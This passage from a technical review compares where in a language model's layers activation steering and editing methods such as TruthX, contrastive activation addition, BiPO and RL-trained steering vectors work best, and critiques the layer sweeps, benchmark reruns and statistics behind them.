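The editing strength, α, adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tuned it separately for the two tasks, and both the paper and their published code use 4.5 for multiple choice and 1.0 for written answers. If the best strength differs that much between tasks, the best layer could differ too. They don't state which strength they used for the single-module edits. Because the decoder learns to reproduce the real gap between true and false activations, Δ should be larger where activations are larger, so using one α at every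 depth should be fairer than it would be with a plain steering vector. A late module might still need a different strength from a middle one.

### One module, five or ten

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many modules TruthX edits, always starting from the top of the ranking. These are the True\*Info scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 31.90% unedited:

| Modules edited | α = −1.0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
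|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.11 | 31.29 | 32.40 | 35.66 |
| 5 | 8.57 | 50.45 | 56.81 | 62.72 |
| 10 | 7.71 | 51.70 | 59.47 | 65.45 |

At full strength, editing the single best-ranked module gained less than 4 points, about twice the standard error of one score. Editing five gained almost 31 points, well over five times as much, and going from five to ten added fewer than 3. Five modules at a tenth of the strength did much better than one at full strength, so spreading the edit across modules mattered more than making it stronger. A likely reason is that the edits reinforce one another. TruthX computes Δ from the current activation, and earlier edits have already changed the activations that later modules start from.

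This makes the layer sweep weaker support for the method's choice of modules. The sweep ranks modules by what each does alone, but on written answers even the top-ranked module does little alone. The ten best single modules may not be the best ten together, because neighbouring modules could duplicate one another's effect while a more distant one adds something new. To test this, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to compare their ten with ten others, such as ten spread evenly over the model. Their table varies only how many of the top-ranked modules the method edits.

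Zhang and colleagues also cut the training and validation data from 408 questions to 40, leaving 10 questions to rank 64 modules. True\*Info fell only from 65.8% to 63.8%, averaged over three runs. If they reranked the modules for each run, as the method implies, the ten selected modules probably changed quite a bit without much effect on the score. But even a noisy ranking could have favored the middle layers, since probe accuracy is higher throughout them. So the experiment suggests that the exact modules don't matter much, but it leaves open whether they need to come from the middle layers.

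### A fine-tuning study that borrowed the rule

In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) used TruthX's ranking to choose which modules of Llama-2-7B to fine-tune. They trained the model to recall a relevant fact and then answer from it. Training the ten selected modules gave an MC1 of 51.29% and an MC2 of 72.97%, compared with 50.31% and 71.85% for training all layers.

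The difference in MC1 is 8 questions out of 817. Each figure is also the highest that version reached during training, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates both figures by an unknown amount. The result is consistent with either a small advantage for the selected modules or no advantage.

Both figures probably depend mostly on TruthX. Fine-tuning alone left Llama-2-7B at 24.48%, slightly below its original 24.60%, while TruthX alone raised it to 50.67%. The scores in the module comparison match those Hu and colleagues report for fine-tuned models with TruthX applied on top, so fine-tuning seems to have changed TruthX's result by less than a point in either direction. Their listed settings also restrict training to the attention modules' output matrices, which would have left any FFN modules among the ten unchanged. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether TruthX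 found the right modules.

### Independent reruns

Hu and colleagues reproduced the TruthX result for Llama-2-7B, getting an MC1 of 50.67%, close to the 49.94% that Zhang and colleagues reported. They used the official auto-encoder with ten modules and α = 4.5. On FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the factually correct continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.3% on passages from Wikipedia but fell from 72.2% to 63.7% on news. Zhang and colleagues had found small gains on both with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Hu and colleagues suspect that TruthX is overfitted to TruthfulQA.

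A rerun on Llama-2-7B-Chat went worse. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, used TruthX as a baseline for a method of their own, with 409 test questions and GPT-4 as the judge. TruthX improved written answers by about 5 points, compared with 34 in the original study, and didn't improve MC1 at all. The table sets this beside the original result and a third study of the same model, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, who tested another method:

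| Study | Method tested | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | TruthX | 31.9 → 65.5 | 34.6 → 54.2 |
| *TruthFlow* | TruthX | 44.6 → 49.5 | 32.0 → 31.5 |
| *TruthFlow* | TruthFlow | 44.6 → 54.9 | 32.0 → 34.5 |
| *Adaptive Activation Steering* | Adaptive Activation Steering | 48.6 → 65.5 | 33.8 → 36.7 |

The unedited model's True\*Info differs by almost 17 points between studies, more than many methods gain, so gains from different studies aren't comparable. Different judges, prompts and test questions could explain the difference. For example, Adaptive Activation Steering ended at the same True\*Info as TruthX but started much higher, so its gain looks half as large.

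The unedited models scored within about three points of each other, so differences in baseline can't explain the missing gain in MC1. The multiple-choice test may have used a lower strength than Zhang and colleagues' 4.5, or a different prompt. Until someone finds the cause, the MC1 gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat is less certain than the original paper suggests. The layer sweep also relied on MC1, but both reruns tested only the complete method, so the reruns neither confirm nor contradict the advantage of layers 10–20.

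### Where later truthfulness methods intervene

Several later methods still choose their locations with probes. Adaptive Activation Steering returns to attention heads. It computes the difference between true and false activations for each question, sorts these differences into clusters, and trains a separate set of probes for each cluster. Within every cluster it keeps the heads with the most accurate probes. It then adjusts the push to the state of each head, multiplying the steering vector by

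α(1 − p + β)

where p is the probe's estimate that the activation is already truthful and β is a constant. With β = 0, a head that the probe rates 90% truthful gets a push of 0.1α and one that it rates 20% truthful gets 0.8α. Activations that already look truthful therefore move less than they would under a fixed vector. The query-routed method that Liao and colleagues published in 2026 also starts from a probe ranking, the one that favours layers 10 to 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

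TruthFlow edits one layer and computes a different vector for every question. In Wang and colleagues' plot of activations at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the shift from the false answer to the true one often pointed away from the average shift, so they trained a network to predict each question's shift from the activation at its last token. TruthFlow keeps only the part of the prediction that lies along the main directions found in the training data, multiplies it by a strength, and adds it at every token. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nearly all of the improvement came from the filtering. True\*Info was 48.0% without steering, 48.2% with the unfiltered prediction and 61.2% with the filtered one.

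Wang and colleagues chose the layer by comparing five on written answers, which Zhang and colleagues did not test in their sweep. Layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 38% of the way through the model, scored 61.2%. The other four scored 54.4%, 54.1%, 44.5% and 44.3%, and the last two scores are lower than the model's score without steering. Even with 409 questions, these differences are large enough to show that the choice of layer matters a lot for this method. Layer 12's score is identical to the one in their main results, which suggests that they compared layers on the test questions. That would somewhat inflate the best layer's score.

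TruthX describes all five layers as intermediate, so the comparison offers no direct evidence about late ones. To justify staying in the middle, it cites studies suggesting that middle layers process abstract content while deeper layers mainly predict the next word. It also follows earlier methods that steer a single middle layer, including that of Cao and colleagues.

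## Contrastive activation addition and BiPO: one layer near the middle

TruthX edits ten modules. A simpler approach adds one vector at one layer, and two studies of it shaped how researchers pick that layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with a mean-difference vector, and compared the layers of two chat models. Cao and colleagues then replaced the averaged vector with a trained one in a method called bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), and kept CAA's choice of layer.

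### How CAA computes its vector

Rimsky and colleagues start from questions with two answer options. In one question, the model's developers want to give it a new core goal, and it can accept (A) or object (B). They make two copies of the prompt, one ending in "A" and the other in "B", and record the residual stream at the letter in each copy. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the steering vector is the mean difference in the residual stream between the copies that accept and the copies that object.

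They did this for seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 questions for each. The behaviours include refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Because the two copies differ by only one letter, their shared topic and wording mostly cancel out. The difference between "A" and "B" also cancels in the average if each letter matches the behaviour about equally often.

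The method assumes that a model's activations at the answer letter reflect the behaviour the letter stands for. To check this, Rimsky and colleagues started the model's response with an answer and let it continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat typically went on to justify the answer, even when it would not normally have given it.

To steer, they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, usually with a strength, or multiplier, of 1 or −1.

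### The layer sweep

Rimsky and colleagues steered at every layer in turn, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and tested each layer on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The effect peaked somewhat before or around the middle of the model and shrank towards the later layers. The exact peak differs between two versions of the paper:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers, first version | Best layers, revised version |
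|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 15–17 (47–53%) | 13 and its neighbours (about 41%) |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 15–17 (38–43%) | usually 14 or 15 (35–38%) |

Cao and colleagues write that CAA found the 15th layer best for the 7B model. This matches the first version of the CAA paper, in which Rimsky and colleagues used layer 15 to compare behaviours. In the revised version they steer the 7B model at layer 13, which is also where Im and Li found the peak in their sweep of that model. Different numbering probably doesn't explain the change, since the same team reported both figures. Cao and colleagues may have been slightly off CAA's best layer, but layers 13 and 15 are only 6 percentage points of relative depth apart, and both lie within the range that TruthX favours.

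Rimsky and colleagues point out a weakness in their sweep. They used the same multiplier at every layer and tuned it only after choosing the layer. CAA's vectors should grow with depth as the activations do, so a constant multiplier doesn't necessarily put late layers at a disadvantage, but a late layer might have done better with a different multiplier.

The multiple-choice format is a more serious problem for the last few layers. A vector added after the last layer adds a fixed amount to each word's score, so it can favour "A" or "B" on every question, but not whichever letter matches the behaviour. If the matching letter is A half the time, the gains on half the questions roughly cancel the losses on the rest. Such a vector could still change written answers, for example by making the model more likely to begin with "Yes". A few layers earlier, the model can still combine the vector with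 the question, so the problem should shrink quickly with distance from the output and probably doesn't explain a decline that starts near the middle.

In another, more informative experiment, Rimsky and colleagues added the vector from layer 13 at other layers of the same model. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it had an even larger effect than at layer 13, but the effect fell steeply around layer 17. A fixed vector has less effect as activations grow, but this should produce a gradual decline.

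The vector's direction doesn't seem to change abruptly either. Rimsky and colleagues found that it changes more slowly from layer to layer in the second half of the model. They suggest that the model has already used the information about the behaviour by layer 17, so changing that information has less effect. This would also explain why a probe can succeed at a layer where steering fails.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

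Rimsky and colleagues chose the layer using multiple-choice questions, then tested how steering at that layer changed written answers. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. Multiple-choice scores are the average probability the model gives to the answer that matches the behaviour. For written answers, GPT-4 rated how strongly each showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the scores with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added.

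| Behaviour | Multiple choice (%) | Written answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 20 / 64 / 91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Myopic reward | 40 / 75 / 73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Refusal | 42 / 74 / 89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |
| Sycophancy | 54 / 69 / 62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |

The two measures often give different results. The refusal vector changed the multiple-choice score by up to 47 points but had no effect on written answers. Adding the myopic reward vector had no effect on the multiple-choice score but more than doubled the rating of written answers. The best layer might therefore have been different if the sweep had used written answers, at least for some behaviours.

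### From averaging to training

Cao and colleagues doubted that a model's activations at a forced answer reflect the behaviour that answer represents. In one of their example questions, the user has found buried gold and proposes to keep it secret. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards wealth-seeking with a CAA vector and forced it to answer "A" (keep the gold). The model then advised the user not to claim the gold. If the model contradicts its answer in the next sentence, its activations at the letter may contain little information about seeking wealth.

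BiPO trains the steering vector v instead of computing it from activations. It starts with v = 0 and uses gradient descent to find values that change the model's output in the desired way. The model's own weights stay fixed, so for Llama-2-7B-Chat training adjusts only 4,096 numbers. Each training example is a question with two complete written responses, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite.

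BiPO minimises

loss = −log sigmoid( dβ(Δ_target − Δ_opposite) )

where each Δ is the change that steering makes to the log probability of a response:

Δ = log P(response, steered with dv) − log P(response, unsteered)

The number d is 1 or −1, chosen at random. Cao and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1. The formula comes from direct preference optimization, a form of the preference training that Wang and Veitch borrowed for their edits.

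### One training step

Suppose the target behaviour is wealth-seeking and v is already partly trained. At the start of a step, the program draws four questions with their pairs of responses and picks d at random, in this case d = 1. It runs the model without steering on each question and response, and records the probability the model assigns to each response. It then repeats this with v added to the residual stream at layer 15, at every token. Only the computations in the 17 layers above differ from those in the unsteered run.

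Suppose that, for one question, steering raises the log probability of the wealth-seeking response by 5 and lowers that of the opposite response by 5. If each response is 100 tokens long, the probability of an average token changes by about 5%. The difference between the two Δs is 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, so the loss is 0.31, compared with 0.69 when v was zero.

The program then works backwards from the loss, through layers 32 to 16, to find how a small change in each of the 4,096 numbers would affect the loss. It moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins with four new questions.

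If the program had picked d = −1, it would have subtracted v, and the loss would have rewarded the opposite response. The loss is again 0.31 if subtracting v reverses the two changes, 0.69 if it has no effect, and 1.31 if it makes the model more wealth-seeking, just as adding it does. The random sign therefore trains one vector to work both when added and when subtracted.

While v is small, training with either sign updates it in the same direction, because the model responds almost linearly to a small change. The sign matters once v is large enough that adding and subtracting it no longer have equal and opposite effects.

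The best layer for CAA need not be the best for BiPO. CAA's mean-difference vector depends only on the activations at the chosen layer, while BiPO's trained vector also depends on how all the layers above respond to it. A trained vector could therefore work well at a layer where the average activations barely differ between two behaviours. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that trained edits could work at heads where probes performed poorly.

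### What Cao and colleagues tested about depth

For their main experiments, Cao and colleagues nevertheless chose the layer using CAA. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they took layer 15 from Rimsky and colleagues. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers, they chose layer 13 after running their own CAA sweep over the middle layers with 50 questions from the training set. Fifty questions can reveal a large difference between layers but not a small one, and the sweep didn't test late layers. Using CAA to choose the layer does save a lot of work, because a sweep with trained vectors requires training a separate vector at each layer.

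They ran one such comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training vectors at several layers for 20 passes through the training data at each. Every layer they tried gave some control over the behaviour, and layer 15 gave the most. This supports their choice of layer for that model and suggests that a trained vector doesn't have to be at exactly the right depth to have an effect.

BiPO's comparison of layers provides little evidence about truthfulness. It used vectors trained for twenty passes, the setting for personas, such as power-seeking, and for hallucination, whereas the TruthfulQA vectors were trained for only one. The paper doesn't report a comparison of layers on TruthfulQA.

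Cao and colleagues trained on 327 TruthfulQA questions, pairing true answers with false ones, and tested on 409 others. BiPO substantially improved both MC1 and MC2 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, while CAA barely changed them. Since they used both methods at the same layer, the difference comes from how they obtained the vector. A trained vector at layer 15 can raise these scores, but these results don't show whether a vector at layer 10 or layer 25 would raise them more.

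Rimsky and colleagues also found that their sycophancy vector had only small effects on TruthfulQA. They turned the benchmark into questions with two options and measured the average probability of the correct one. Subtracting the vector raised this from 60% to 62% in the 13B model and by 1 point in the 7B model. Adding it lowered the scores by 3 and 5 points. This is weaker evidence against averaged vectors than the comparison by Cao and colleagues, because a sycophancy vector may have little to do with the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

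BiPO also has an advantage on multiple-choice scores because its training raises the probability of true reference answers relative to false ones, and MC1 and MC2 compare the same kind of probabilities on new questions. Some of the gain could therefore come from style. For example, the benchmark's true answers open with a negation more often than its false ones.

The tests on hallucination are more convincing in this respect because GPT-4 rated written answers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating for fabrication rose from 1.37 to 2.64 when Cao and colleagues added the hallucination vector to Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one case the steered model agreed that NATO is a rock band with members from 30 countries, but it corrected the mistake when they subtracted the vector instead. They steered a single layer to limit computation, and they suggest that steering several might work better.

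### A wider comparison on a 70B model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues compared layers for BiPO more thoroughly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). To study how people respond to AI models that act like friends, they needed a way to make one model more or less "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model is warm, talks about itself and claims to have feelings. They trained vectors on 15,896 examples, at nine layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

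Kirk and colleagues compared the vectors in two rounds. In the first, they applied each vector at a wide range of strengths to 245 test examples and measured how much it favoured relationship-seeking responses and whether it worsened the model's predictions of text. They found that strengths between −2 and 2 were safe. In the second, GPT-4o rated written responses at nine strengths within this range for relationship-seeking and coherence. The researchers then chose the vector that best balanced a strong effect with coherent text, which came from layer 31 of the 70B model, at a relative depth of 39%.

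This procedure avoids two weaknesses of the CAA sweep because it tries several steering strengths at each layer and evaluates generated text. It also uses only trained vectors. Kirk and colleagues report that intermediate layers worked better than early or late ones.

There is little evidence about late layers, however. In the 80-layer 70B model, they tried layers between 9 and 41, which reaches only about halfway through the model. In the 32-layer 8B model, they tried layers between 5 and 23. If they spaced the seven layers evenly, only layer 23 was in the last third. Their comparison supports layer 31 of the 70B model over earlier layers and those just after it, but it can't rule out that a vector near the end of that model would have worked as well.

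Raising the strength of the layer 31 vector by 1 increased the model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. An equivalent change in a written instruction raised the score by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. At strengths between −1 and 1, the steered model stayed within 2–5% of its original performance on most of 12 standard benchmarks. Kirk and colleagues then used the steered model in trials with more than 3,500 people.

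### Where BiPO does badly

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had much less success with BiPO in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They tested it on AxBench, a benchmark where the steered model must follow an instruction while working an unrelated concept, such as apple trees, into its answer. A language model judges whether the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2.

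The table compares BiPO with three other ways to obtain a steering vector for two Gemma 2 models, which have 26 and 42 layers. "Likelihood" vectors are trained to make the response that contains the concept more probable. RePS is the method Wu and colleagues propose. The last column shows the results of prompting without steering.

| Model and layer | Relative depth | BiPO | Likelihood | RePS | Mean-difference | Prompt |
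|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 38% | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.297 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.178 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.322 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 74% | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.158 | 1.072 |

BiPO scored far below the other trained vectors in all four rows, and below the mean-difference vector in three of them. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because BiPO compares the steered model with the unsteered one, which discourages large departures from normal behaviour.

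The loss function shows how this could happen. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is to fix some code. An answer that mentions the bridge might have a log probability 100 lower than a normal answer. Once the vector has closed half of that gap, the BiPO loss is below 0.01 and further training can barely reduce it, yet the normal answer is still vastly more probable. RePS drops the comparison with the unsteered model and gives extra weight to responses to which the model initially assigns low probability.

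The amount of data may also matter. Wu and colleagues trained each vector on 72 pairs of responses. Cao and colleagues had more than 600 training examples for most of their personas, and Kirk and colleagues had thousands.

Wu and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues (2025) for the finding that BiPO is less effective in models of the size that companies deploy. Wu and colleagues' own results neither confirm nor refute this. BiPO scored about the same on the 9B model as on the 2B model, while the prompt scored around 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, so BiPO fell further behind. They give no BiPO scores for their two larger models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

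Kirk and colleagues got BiPO to work on a 70B model, so the method can work at a larger size. Warmth may be an easier behaviour to steer towards. A chat model is already fairly likely to write a warm reply, so BiPO has to change it much less than it does to get a bridge into a programming answer.

In AxBench, every type of vector did worse at the later layer. The trained vectors lost between 13% and 30% of their score, and the mean-difference vectors lost 40% and 51%. These drops seem unlikely to come from a harder list of concepts. Each row uses its own list of 500, but the prompt scored almost the same on both lists for each model.

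This is better evidence for steering near the middle than BiPO's own ablation, since it covers two models, many concepts, and layers well into the last third. It also suggests that training partly offsets the disadvantage of a late layer. But Wu and colleagues tried only two layers in each model, and the later one is about three quarters of the way up, with 6 layers after it in the 2B model and 11 in the 9B model.

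## Steering vectors trained at each layer, including the last ones

BiPO's comparisons covered only some of a model's layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at every layer, including the last, of two models and examined how vectors at different depths change the output. They trained the vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, so their results bear on truthfulness only indirectly.

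### Training on right and wrong answers

The two models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 28-layer model specialised for mathematics, and the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As in BiPO, training changes only the vector. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check the final answer, whereas BiPO learns from pairs of written responses.

At each training step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 128 problems. A program checks the answers and gives each solution a reward r. The weight of a solution in the update is its advantage:

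a = r − average reward for that problem

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update changes the vector to make the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, has no effect because all its advantages are zero.

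Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at all layers together, then a single vector at one layer at a time. They tested each version on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent when the model always picks the most probable next token. The row for each third of the model gives the mean of the published single-layer scores in that third.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
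|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One layer, first third (average) | 40.0 | 24.3 |
| One layer, middle third (average) | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| One layer, last third (average) | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Best layer in the whole model | 43.9 (layer 15) | 26.6 (layer 10) |
| Best layer in the last third | 40.8 (layer 25) | 24.2 (layer 26) |
| Next-to-last layer | 39.6 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 38.7 | 21.6 |
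| All layers | 42.6 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.0 | 28.4 |

Late layers did worse than middle ones in both models, but by very different amounts relative to the total gain. In Qwen, a vector at layer 25 raised accuracy by 16 points, which is 90% of the gain from steering all layers. Layer 25 is the 26th of 28, because Sinii and colleagues number layers from 0. In Llama, vectors in the last third of the layers raised accuracy by only one point on average.

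Small differences between layers mean little. Two of the six test sets come from AIME and have only 30 problems each, so one of those problems moves the average by more than half a point. The best layer is also the one with the highest score among 28 or 32 on the test problems, which probably explains why steering layer 15 of Qwen appears to beat steering all the layers together. In this table, steering all layers scores about three points below full fine-tuning in each model, although Sinii and colleagues describe their vectors as matching it.

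They also tested the models with sampling, where the model picks each word at random according to its probability. Qwen then scored 14.3% without steering, about 40% with a vector at layer 14, 16 or 25, and 42.9% with vectors at every layer. No single layer matched all-layer steering in this test. Sinii and colleagues suggest that one vector can push the model in the right direction but can't make the right words probable enough.

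In Qwen, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 did unusually poorly, scoring 31.4% and 33.4%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to a step at the start of layer 25 that rescales the layer's input. A vector trained just after that step did about as well as one at layer 25. Testing only layer 23 would have underestimated the last third of the model, and the AxBench comparison of BiPO with other vectors tried only one late layer per model.

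### Reading a vector as words

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, translates a vector into word preferences. It multiplies the vector v by W, the matrix that turns the final state of the residual stream into word scores:

score for a word = w · v

where w is the word's row in W. Suppose that vectors had two numbers, v was (2, 1), and the rows for "To", "So" and "solution" were (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The scores would be 7, 3 and −2, so v would favour "To" and discourage "solution".

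This reading can be misleading for a vector added at an early layer, because later layers transform the vector before it reaches W. For the last layer, the reading is nearly exact apart from the rescaling just before W. When Sinii and colleagues applied it to Qwen's last-layer vector, the top word was "To", with a score of 42.5, but their calculation leaves out the rescaling. The actual bonus must be far smaller, since a bonus of 42.5 would make the model write almost nothing but "To".

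The model adds the vector at every token, but a bonus for "To" matters most where "To" is already a plausible next word. A bonus of 2, for example, multiplies the odds of a word by about 7.4. If "To" has a 20% chance of opening the solution, that rises to 65%. In the middle of an equation, where its chance might be 1 in 100,000, it rises only to about 7 in 100,000. On 256 problems, Sinii and colleagues found that the largest increases were for "To" as the first word of the solution.

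Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. So most of that vector's gain comes from a better opening word. The unsteered model may often begin in a way that leads to a poor solution, while "To" commits it to explaining a method.

The last-layer vector worked much less well in Llama. It also acts mainly on the first word there, making "Step" more likely, but it barely changed accuracy when the model always chose its most probable word. With sampling, it raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, compared with 26.1% for steering all layers. Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions, which may have left less to gain from a better opening.

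### One layer before the end

A steering vector at layer 26 of Qwen has one more layer to pass through. To test that layer's role, Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points inside it. The vector kept part of its effect when added at the end of the layer, where it could only act directly on the word scores, and more than half when added between the attention module and the FFN. The FFN therefore accounts for much of the gain beyond the vector's direct effect on the word scores.

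Attention contributes in a simpler way. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. If steering shifts every token's vector x by the same s, then

Σ weight × (x + s) = Σ weight × x + s

The average shifts by s whatever the weights are, so the head passes on a fixed vector (again leaving aside the rescaling). Adding the steering vector to the information a single head passes on recovered the rest of the gain. Adding it to the parts of a head that determine the weights had little effect. Sinii and colleagues also trained a new vector directly between attention and the FFN. With sampling, it reached 38.8%, the same as the original vector at layer 26.

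The vector changes more than the first word. It makes "To" more likely at the start of paragraphs and replaces "solution" with "calculations", which Sinii and colleagues think may stop the model from finishing too early. It also makes new lines and the # that starts a Python comment more likely.

### What the middle layers do

The vectors from all layers except the last shift the residual stream at the output in nearly the same average direction (average cosine similarity 0.9). According to the logit lens, this shared direction makes Korean, Chinese, Thai and Arabic tokens less likely. Sinii and colleagues suspect that such tokens interfere with solving problems written in English.

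This doesn't explain why the middle layers work best, since the less effective layers produce a similar average shift. An average also leaves out how a vector's effect varies with context, which is where the layers above it could matter most. Sinii and colleagues leave open how the middle-layer vectors work.

### How a change travels through the model

Some of the differences between contexts show up when the change passes from layer to layer. Sinii and colleagues ran the model on the same text with and without a vector, then subtracted the two residual streams at each later layer. They compared the change at each token with the average change, and with the vector they had trained separately at that later layer. These are the cosine similarities for a vector added at layer 14 of Qwen:

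| Measured at layer | Similarity to the average change | Similarity to that layer's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 27 (last) | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The change is identical at every token at layer 14, so its similarity to the average starts at 1. It then varies more and more from token to token, as expected if later layers turn a uniform change into corrections that fit the context. At the last layer it becomes more uniform again. Llama shows a similar pattern, but the similarity is lowest in the middle of the model. For a vector added at Llama's first layer, it falls to 0.24 by layer 11 and rises to 0.57 at the end.

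The change does not come to resemble the vectors trained at later layers. Their similarities, 0.05 to 0.15, are very low, though above chance. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different depths appear to work by different mechanisms, even when they lead to the same behaviour.

But low similarity is fairly weak evidence for this, because very different vectors can work at the same layer. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight sets of vectors on science questions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first set scored 67.5% and the eighth still scored 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues tried something similar with three vectors at layers 14 and 15 of their model, but accuracy dropped with each new vector.

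Combining vectors gives better evidence that a late vector can contribute something a middle one doesn't. In Qwen, adding the layer 25 vector and the one from layer 14 or 16 together worked nearly as well as steering all layers, while vectors from neighbouring layers often interfered with each other. In Llama, however, most pairs did no better than the stronger vector alone, and many did worse.

### Letting the strength depend on the token

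Cai and colleagues looked more closely at why late layers do worse. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families. For each model, they trained a copy by reinforcement learning, then trained vectors to make the original imitate the copy. Adding one vector at each of several layers, usually layers 5 to 20, recovered more than 85% of the copy's improvement on most tasks.

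When only one layer was edited, a fixed vector worked well at low and middle layers but got worse near the output. Retraining that layer's weights instead worked at every depth, so a late layer can produce the improvement, but not through a fixed vector. The training signal was about as strong at late layers as at early ones, and longer training didn't close the gap.

Cai and colleagues then let the strength vary:

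h′ = h + g(h)b

Here b is a fixed vector and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at each token. Varying the vector's strength in this way improved results at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of trainable values but a constant g did not, so the benefit came from varying the strength. At late layers, g was mostly close to 0 or 1, so the vector was either nearly off or nearly fully on. At lower layers, g took a wide range of values.

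Logit lens results suggest why a late vector needs a switch to turn it on and off. Fixed vectors from low and middle layers didn't clearly promote particular words, but those near the output promoted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". These words help when the model's reasoning has gone wrong but hinder it otherwise, and a fixed vector promotes them in both cases. A middle-layer vector can avoid this problem if later layers adjust its effect to the context.

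Sinii and colleagues also tried a variable strength in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It beat a fixed strength at every layer. It matched all-layer steering at the first 20 layers but fell short of it at the last eight, so a switch may not fully remove the disadvantage of late layers.

Their fixed vectors nevertheless did much better in Qwen's late layers than the results of Cai and colleagues would suggest. The difference may be due to the starting models. Adding a fixed vector can make a model begin its solutions with "To", which helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B a lot. The models that Cai and colleagues used already had more training in reasoning or following instructions, so they probably had less to gain from such simple changes.

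### From mathematics to truthfulness

Late vectors could do worse on truthfulness than on mathematics. "To" is a reasonable first word for almost any solution, but "No" is the right first word for only some answers about common misconceptions, so a last-layer vector that favours "No" would correct some answers and spoil others. Both studies found that a vector in the last third of the layers can achieve a lot on some tasks, but neither tested truthfulness, so we can't estimate from their results how much such a vector could improve True\*Info or MC1.

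*Steering Awareness* (2025) trained six models to detect when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. Most experiments added the vector at about 67% of the model's depth, and detection stayed reliable between 50% and 83%. The remaining layers can therefore still detect a vector added at 83%, but this doesn't show that a vector added there steers the model's answers well.

*Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that describes images by adding vectors only at the tokens that represent the image. Steering weakened with depth for a reason specific to those tokens. Setting them to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on how coherent the model's descriptions were, which suggests that later layers made little use of them. A late vector at the tokens of the written answer wouldn't have this problem.

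*TrustMI* (2026) used BiPO to control how far a model trusts its user, and compared a vector at layer 13, about 40% of the way through the model, with vectors at every layer. The layer 13 vector alone had only part of the effect, and reduced performance on harmless tasks correspondingly less. The researchers chose layer 13 based on earlier studies and didn't try a late layer alone, so the extra effect could have come from the late layers or from steering more layers.

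## LayerNavigator and TopoSteer: scoring layers without steering at each one

A layer sweep is practical when only one layer is steered, but a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers and 4,960 possible sets of three. Finding the best single layer, then the best second layer to add to it, then the best third takes only 93 tests, but that is still a lot to repeat for every behaviour.

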